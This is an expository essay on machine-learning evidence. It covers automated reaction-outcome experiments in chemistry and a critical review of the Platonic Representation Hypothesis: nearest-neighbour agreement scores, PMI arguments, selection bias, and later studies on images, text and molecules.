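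Robots can routinely collect failures because they record every result, publishable or not. *Scaling High-Throughput Experimentation Unlocks Robust Reaction-Outcome Prediction* (2025) describes models trained on such data, with up to 100,000 reactions of one type. In a contest to pick Suzuki couplings that would work, 87.1% of the model's choices were correct when it selected enough reactions to find half of the successes, compared with 60.8% for chemists with doctorates.

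A model can also choose which experiments to run. Angello, Rathore and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm and a robot together to search for reaction conditions that suit many different molecules (*Closed-loop optimization of general reaction conditions for heteroaryl Suzuki-Miyaura coupling*). The conditions they found doubled yields, according to Chemistry World's *All Suzuki–Miyaura articles*.

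For *Robust out-of-distribution prediction of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions*, Neves, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran 11,300 new reactions on automated equipment at the pharmaceutical company Johnson & Johnson. They designed the first round to cover varied conditions. For the next two rounds, they used a model to search 64 million possible reactions, favouring those whose outcomes it predicted with the least certainty. Adding published results from similar equipment brought the total to about 27,500.

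They then took 11 pairs of molecules that had failed to react in earlier experiments. A model ranked 1,092 combinations of catalyst, base and solvent for each pair, and chemists tried the top four. Of these 44 reactions, 27 gave a yield above 10%, and 10 of the 11 pairs reacted at least once. This is a useful result, but six of the pairs had previously failed under only one set of conditions. They did not compare the model's choices with four combinations picked by a chemist or at random, so it is hard to say how much the model contributed.

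Neves and colleagues also report that variety in the training data matters more than quantity. Across eight datasets, one measure of performance on unfamiliar reactions had a correlation of 0.79 with a score for variety and 0.60 with the number of reactions. However, the variety score itself includes the number of reactions, and the rank correlation is slightly higher for the number of reactions (0.48) than for the score (0.45). Eight datasets are too few to tell whether variety or quantity matters more.

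### In defence of expert choice

Chemists have good reasons not to experiment at random. They usually want to make a drug or a material, and data about molecules that nobody wants may not help. Some choices are also popular because they work well. Jia and colleagues mention polyethylene glycol, an additive that appears in 36% of the entries in a large database of protein structures. Its success rate is 59%, and some proteins will not crystallise with other additives, so it may be underused.

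Random experiments can also be a poor use of time. If a reaction has a known probability p of success, the average information gained by running it, in bits, is

H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

In the test by Jia and colleagues, 37% of the random reactions worked, so each provided 0.95 bits of information, close to the maximum of 1. If only 1% had worked, each would have provided 0.08 bits, and the researchers would have needed about 12 times as many reactions to learn as much. Their success rate was high because they already knew which metal, temperature and pH range to use. They randomised two quantities within limits set by experts. Choosing the reactions whose outcomes a model predicts with the least confidence, as Neves and colleagues did, can keep the probability of success away from 0 and 1 without relying on habit.

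Joshua Schrier and Alex Norquist, two of the chemists behind the random experiments, accept much of this in *Rolling the dice again*. They say random choice is a better way to build a dataset than relying on people, though not the best way. Their laboratory now begins new projects by finding the limits within which a reaction works, and they admit it is hard to postpone making good crystals. They have also moved towards robots that can run many more reactions.

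People still decide what to study when experiments are automated. The Johnson & Johnson team chose the reaction and excluded molecules with undesirable structures before the model chose anything. When the model recommended conditions for the 11 failed pairs, it could pick only catalysts, bases and solvents with at least 400 results each in the data, so it could not recommend any that earlier chemists had neglected.

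## Agreement between independently trained models

In the cases so far, researchers could check a model against independent knowledge, such as a street map, the rules of a game or a new experiment. For most of what models learn, nobody has such a check, but comparing models with one another is an indirect substitute. People make photographs and text in different ways and for different reasons. If a model trained only on photographs and a model trained only on text still arrange things alike, the arrangement may come from the world rather than from either kind of record.

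Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) generalized this idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that neural networks are converging on a single statistical model of reality, even when their designs, training data and tasks differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, training data are the shadows, and better models recover more of the objects that cast them. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the work began in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when larger models were improving at many tasks for unclear reasons.

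### Counting shared neighbours

The individual numbers in two models' embeddings have no common meaning, so comparing them directly is useless. But researchers can compare which items each model places close together. For mutual nearest-neighbour scoring, they take pictures with captions, give the pictures to an image model and the captions to a language model, and list the k nearest neighbours of every item in each model. The score for item i is

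sᵢ = (number of neighbours on both lists) / k

and the overall score is the average over all items. An invented example with five captioned pictures and k = 2 shows how this works:

| Item | Nearest two, image model | Nearest two, language model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | Wolf, poodle | Poodle, sledge | 0.5 |
| Wolf | Husky, poodle | Husky, poodle | 1 |
| Poodle | Husky, wolf | Husky, sofa | 0.5 |
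| Sledge | Sofa, husky | Husky, wolf | 0.5 |
| Sofa | Sledge, poodle | Poodle, husky | 0.5 |

The overall score is 0.6. Two models that picked neighbours at random would score k/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of items. Here that is 2/4, or 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is hardly any evidence of agreement. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia with k = 10, which gives a chance score of about 0.01.

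### The original evidence

Language models that predicted text better agreed more closely with image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. But the scores reached only 0.16, meaning that a language model and an image model shared an average of 1.6 out of 10 neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

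They also compared 78 image models. Models that did well on more tasks in a standard set had more similar embeddings, while the weak models differed from one another in many ways. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2 also scored higher on tests of common sense and school mathematics. That doesn't show that the agreement caused the higher scores, because a larger model trained on more text would probably improve on both.

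Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. The first is the number of tasks. Fewer arrangements of the same items work for a hundred tasks than for one, so a model that can do more tasks has fewer possible arrangements. The second is capacity, since a larger network is more likely to be able to reach the best arrangement, if there is one. The third is a bias towards simplicity. Networks tend to find simple ways to fit their data, and Huh and colleagues think that larger ones do so more strongly.

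All three would also make models converge if their training data were distorted. Capacity and simplicity help different networks find the same fit to the data, whatever the data contain. The argument from many tasks assumes that a model that makes fewer errors on its dataset will also make fewer errors about reality. This is reasonable for a random sample but much less so for pictures that people chose to take. Huh and colleagues partly accept this point, since they expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less but reproduce them more accurately.

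### Why ideal learners would agree

The formal version of the argument starts from an idealised world that consists of a sequence of separate events. A learner receives observations of these events, such as pictures. Some pairs of observations come from events close together in time and others come from random moments, and the learner has to tell which pairs are which. The best possible guess depends on PMI(a, b), the pointwise mutual information of the two observations a and b. If the learner judges each pair from the dot product of the two embeddings, which multiplies them number by number and adds the results, then with enough data its embeddings f will satisfy

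f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + constant

Huh and colleagues then assume that every event produces exactly one picture and every picture comes from exactly one event. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the events they show. If the same holds for sentences, the PMI of two sentences equals the PMI of the matching pictures, and a text model and an image model end up with the same dot products. Their embeddings can differ only by a rotation or reflection, so each item has the same neighbours in both models. Huh and colleagues offer this as one possible form of the shared model, and it covers only learners that compare pairs in this way.

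As a practical example, they measured how often colours occur together in small photographs and used the resulting PMI to arrange the colours. The layout was roughly the same as the one language models learn from text, and both resembled CIELAB, the colour space that Abdou and colleagues used. But that layout reflects human vision, as do a camera's three colour channels, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the models would also agree about light.

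### What selection does to the argument

Observation is not one-to-one when people decide what to record. Most events produce no picture and no sentence, and the caption "banana" fits both a yellow banana and a green one. Selection would change the PMI even if every record were accurate. In the dogs and beetles example, photographing dogs more readily lowered the PMI of "dog" and "indoors" from 1.75 to 0.33.

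The general rule is simple when the influences on selection multiply. Suppose people record a scene that contains a and b with probability s(a) · s(b), and the learner takes its random pairs from the same records. Then

PMI_data(a, b) = PMI_world(a, b) − m(a) − m(b) + constant

where m(a) is the logarithm of the average value of s among the things that occur with a. If people over-record dogs, m is higher for places where dogs are common, so PMI values for those places fall compared with the values for other places.

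For any four things, the logarithm of the odds ratio is a sum of PMI values in which every m appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

ln(odds ratio) = PMI(a, b) + PMI(c, d) − PMI(a, d) − PMI(c, b) = [f(a) − f(c)] · [f(b) − f(d)]

All four PMI values for the dogs and beetles differ between the world and the photographs, but this sum is 3.25, the logarithm of 25.8, in both. The last part of the equation expresses this result in terms of embeddings. In this idealised setting, selection of this kind moves the embeddings as a whole relative to zero but preserves the distances between them. The nearest-neighbour score can still change, because it compares the embeddings' directions from zero.

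Selection for particular combinations does not cancel out of the PMI. If people record dogs on surfboards ten times as often as selection for dogs and for surfboards separately would predict, the PMI of "dog" and "surfboard" rises by about ln 10, or 2.3. Photographers and writers are likely to share this interest, and if they do, image models and text models will agree on the same inflated value. When the two groups select differently, as when writers mention green bananas but not yellow ones, the models should disagree. Agreement between the models is therefore evidence against a distortion that affects only pictures or only text, but not against one that affects both.

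### Fifteen million neighbours

Measured agreement also depends on how many items the models search. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared DINOv2 with the language model OpenLlama. The agreement score for the 10 nearest neighbours was 0.135 when the models searched 1,024 items. It fell to 0.008 when they searched 15 million items for neighbours of the same 1,024 pictures and captions. For the single nearest neighbour, the score fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

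In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing better is available. If the set contains only one other dog, for example, both models pick it as the nearest neighbour of a husky. In a collection of millions, they may make different but equally sensible choices. The image model might pick another husky lying in the same position, while the language model picks a caption about huskies pulling a sledge.

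A larger collection makes the test harder for any two models, so Koepke and colleagues repeated it with models of the same kind. As the collection grew to a million items, two sizes of OpenLlama still picked the same nearest caption 59% to 62% of the time, and two sizes of DINOv2 picked the same picture 35% to 45% of the time. Agreement between DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP, which come from different developers and training methods, also fell much less than agreement between image and language models. The size of the collection alone therefore can't explain the fall in agreement between image and language models.

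Agreement did hold when k grew with the collection to stay at 1% of it. In a collection of a million pictures, that means the nearest 10,000, which for a picture of a dog would include many other dogs. Image and language models thus agree on broad categories, but mostly not on which members of a category are most alike. Even a score of 0.008 is more than 10,000 times the chance score of 10 in 15 million. Koepke and colleagues accept that this is real agreement, but argue that models with the same representation would agree at every level of detail.

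Koepke and colleagues' results also limit the claim that better language models agree more with image models. With a million items, that trend disappeared when k was 10 and returned when k was 1% of the collection. They then ran the original test, with its 1,024 items, on 55 language models. When they measured ability with four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the stronger recent models did not follow the original trend, and their agreement with DINOv2 seemed to level off. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or by HellaSwag, the test of common sense from the original study. They did not try improving both kinds of model together, although the levelling off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2.

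One obvious possible explanation is that short captions leave out most of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini model write descriptions of around 500 words for the million pictures. The longer descriptions raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the collection grew. In a separate test on ImageNet, agreement stopped improving once the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words. These results weaken this explanation but don't rule it out, because models that write captions tend to omit what people omit.

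The ImageNet test also used the labels to separate broad structure from fine detail. It measured agreement between two models as the rank correlation between their lists of distances between items. When each class was reduced to its average, the correlation between image and language models was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 between the least similar pair of image models. The corresponding percentage was 77% to 85% for the order of pictures within a class, and only 51% to 58% for all pictures together.

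Koepke and colleagues conclude that the gap is widest in fine detail. The figures only partly support this, because models agreed about as well within classes as between class averages. Nearly all pairs of pictures in the full comparison come from different classes, so much of the disagreement seems to be about how individual pictures relate to pictures of other things, such as whether a particular picture of a dog is more similar to a picture of a sofa or a sledge.

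They also borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt*, the world as a particular animal perceives it, and suggest that image and language models have overlapping Umwelten. On this view, a high score means one can translate between two models' representations, not that the representations are becoming the same.

### Similarity that arises by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different problem with the evidence. Global measures, which compare all the similarities between items in one model with all those in another at once, can show similarity between unrelated embeddings. With 1,024 items and up to 8,192 numbers for each, embeddings can match by chance in many ways, and in even more ways when the models are wider. The original study also reported the best match among all pairs of layers. Deeper models have more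 pairs, so their best match is higher even if every match is due to chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, recalculated the score and repeated this many times. They took the value τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed and computed

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the real score s is below τ. If s is 0.40 and τ is 0.30, for example, the calibrated score is 0.14. When they compared the best-matching layers, they also took the best match in every shuffle.

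After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common global measure. On mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with image models about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, in which models converge only on local neighbourhoods. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models that agreed on the whole layout would also agree on neighbours.

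Koepke and colleagues interpret this result differently. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, and at that size agreement reflects only broad categories. In their view, the local agreement that survived the correction and the global agreement that mostly vanished both measure the same coarse overlap. Their results support the claim that the local agreement is coarse, because agreement on truly close neighbours collapsed in larger collections. It is less clear why the two measurements would then react so differently to the correction. CKA may depend mainly on a few broad divisions that even weak models have learned, which would leave little room for a trend.

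The correction affects the evidence for convergence more than the evidence for shared structure. Koepke and colleagues still measured a CKA of 0.82, out of a maximum of 1, between image and language models when they used detailed descriptions of the same 1,024 pictures.

Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, one of the four researchers behind the hypothesis, for discussing their disagreements, but do not report his answers. The original study contains a partial reply. Huh and colleagues found that more descriptive captions raised agreement. They suggest that two models can agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and by the models' own capacity, though they say this limit might or might not matter in practice. The newer results suggest that it matters a good deal, at least for pictures and text.

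### Five separate claims

Some of the dispute comes from treating several claims as one. Ramidi and Scharp identify five separate claims and argue that Huh and colleagues defend all five without distinguishing them.

| Thesis | Claim | Also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Representational alignment | Embeddings from different languages and media share a common structure | – |
| Convergent alignment | The shared structure is growing | Representational alignment |
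| Alignment accuracy | The shared structure represents the world accurately | Representational alignment |
| Increasing accuracy | Its accuracy is increasing | Alignment accuracy |
| Platonic representation | It represents the fundamental structure of reality | Alignment accuracy |

Gröger and colleagues' corrections mainly concern the thesis of convergent alignment. Koepke and colleagues' tests concern both that thesis and how detailed the shared structure is. Both studies compare models only with other models, so neither tests accuracy.

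Ramidi and Scharp accept representational alignment, reject the Platonic thesis and take no position on the other three. One of their objections is that the shared structure includes things that don't exist. "Dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English embeddings, and the same is true of the Portuguese equivalents, but no dragon caused this. They also point out that many descriptions depend on the observer. If someone warms one hand and cools the other, then puts both in the same water, it will feel cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one.

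These are good objections to the claim that everything in the shared structure is fundamental, but the structure could still be partly accurate, as the recovered city maps were. The original claim may also be weaker than Ramidi and Scharp take it to be. Huh and colleagues define reality as the probabilities of the events behind the data, and allow that an event might be just a label linking observations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading, in which models converge on the statistics of whatever produces their observations, from a stronger one, in which they recover reality itself. The people who make photographs and text are part of what produces those observations.

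Ramidi and Scharp attribute the shared structure to common human experience. Mountains, trails and tents occur together in the world, and people encounter them together on hiking trips, so they write about and photograph them together. Text and images have similar patterns because both come from people with similar experiences. The world is still the ultimate cause in this account, but its structure reaches the data only through human experience.

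Ramidi and Scharp describe a study that suggests some of the structure does not depend on human language or culture. Cichy and colleagues compared brain recordings from people and macaques for the same 92 pictures of objects, and found that the patterns of similarity were correlated across the two species. However, macaques have eyes much like ours, and people chose the pictures.

The training methods may also cause some of the agreement. Ramidi and Scharp note that many methods, including contrastive training, push embeddings into similar shapes. The shuffling test removes agreement that does not depend on which picture goes with which caption, but it leaves agreement that arises because similar methods keep and discard the same kinds of information.

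### Molecules, materials and proteins

Models of matter are a useful test of the explanation from human experience, because nobody perceives the positions of atoms. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models. Some work with the three-dimensional positions of atoms, some with strings of letters that describe a molecule, and some with the sequences or structures of proteins. The comparison also includes general language models.

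Different kinds of models agreed here too. Agreement between some string models and some models of atomic positions exceeded the highest values in the original study of language and vision. Agreement between protein sequence models and protein structure models was almost twice as strong as that between the string and atomic models. Among models that predict the energy of a material, those with smaller errors had embeddings more like those of the best model. This agreement probably comes from physics rather than shared human perception, because many of the models learned from energies calculated with quantum mechanics. However, models trained on the same approximate calculations will also share any errors in them.

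The one-to-one assumption is also closer to true in chemistry. The small molecules in the comparison were all near their most stable shapes, so a string that lists the atoms and bonds contains most of the information in the three-dimensional model. A photograph contains far more information than its caption. Huh and colleagues argue that one-to-one observation helps models agree. If so, models should agree more about molecules than about captioned pictures, and Edamadaka and colleagues found that they do.

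But selection still affected the models. On materials like those in the training data, models of different designs trained on the same dataset agreed more than models of the same design trained on different datasets. Weak models disagreed with one another, much as the weak image models had in the original study.

Nearly all the models did badly on large molecules unlike anything most of them had been trained on, yet their embeddings contained almost the same information. They had all lost features needed to describe such molecules. On these molecules, models of the same design resembled each other most, whatever their training data. Researchers who measured only agreement might have concluded that the models had learned how to represent these molecules. High agreement is evidence of knowledge only when the models also make accurate predictions.

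The model MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules accurately but agreed only weakly with the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it learned a solution that works for those molecules but transfers poorly to others. Another model did much better than MACE-OFF on a more varied set of molecules, which fits that interpretation.

### Telling the explanations apart

To find out why independently trained models agree, researchers need to vary the world, the selection and the training method separately. Ramidi and Scharp propose using simulated worlds, where the true structure is known and a program can produce pictures, sounds and descriptions of the same events. Researchers could record such a world twice, once at random and once favouring certain combinations, such as dogs on surfboards, and then train an image model and a text model on each record.

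If the models recover the world despite the selection, all four should agree with one another and with the true probabilities. If they learn the world only as it was recorded, the image and text models trained on the same record should agree with each other but differ from those trained on the other record. If the training method causes the agreement, models should still agree after the program scrambles which events occur together.

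*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) compares models that learn to predict the same environment. It reports evidence that they converge, with limits that depend on the models' design. But when every model learns from the same environment under the same selection, we can't tell from their convergence whether the selection shaped the result. Finding out would also require a second record of that environment.

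Outside simulations, sensors that nobody points at interesting things would help. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study of poverty that compared Landsat satellite pictures of neighbourhoods with descriptions that a language model wrote from memory. After the researchers mapped both sets of embeddings into a common space, the median similarity was about 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match. Satellites photograph dull neighbourhoods as well as famous ones, so photographers' choices of subject contribute less to this agreement. But the mapping selects the directions in which the two sets match best, so 0.60 probably overstates their original similarity.

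Ramidi and Scharp also suggest comparing cultures and species. Agreement across cultures would be evidence against local custom as its source, but not against human biology, since people everywhere have much the same eyes and ears. A sharper test would be to train an image model on pictures from a camera with a bee's colour sensitivity, then compare its embeddings with those of a language model. Both models would probably still place huskies near wolves. Their embeddings of colours should match much less closely, because the colour circle that language models learn from text depends on how human eyes respond to light.
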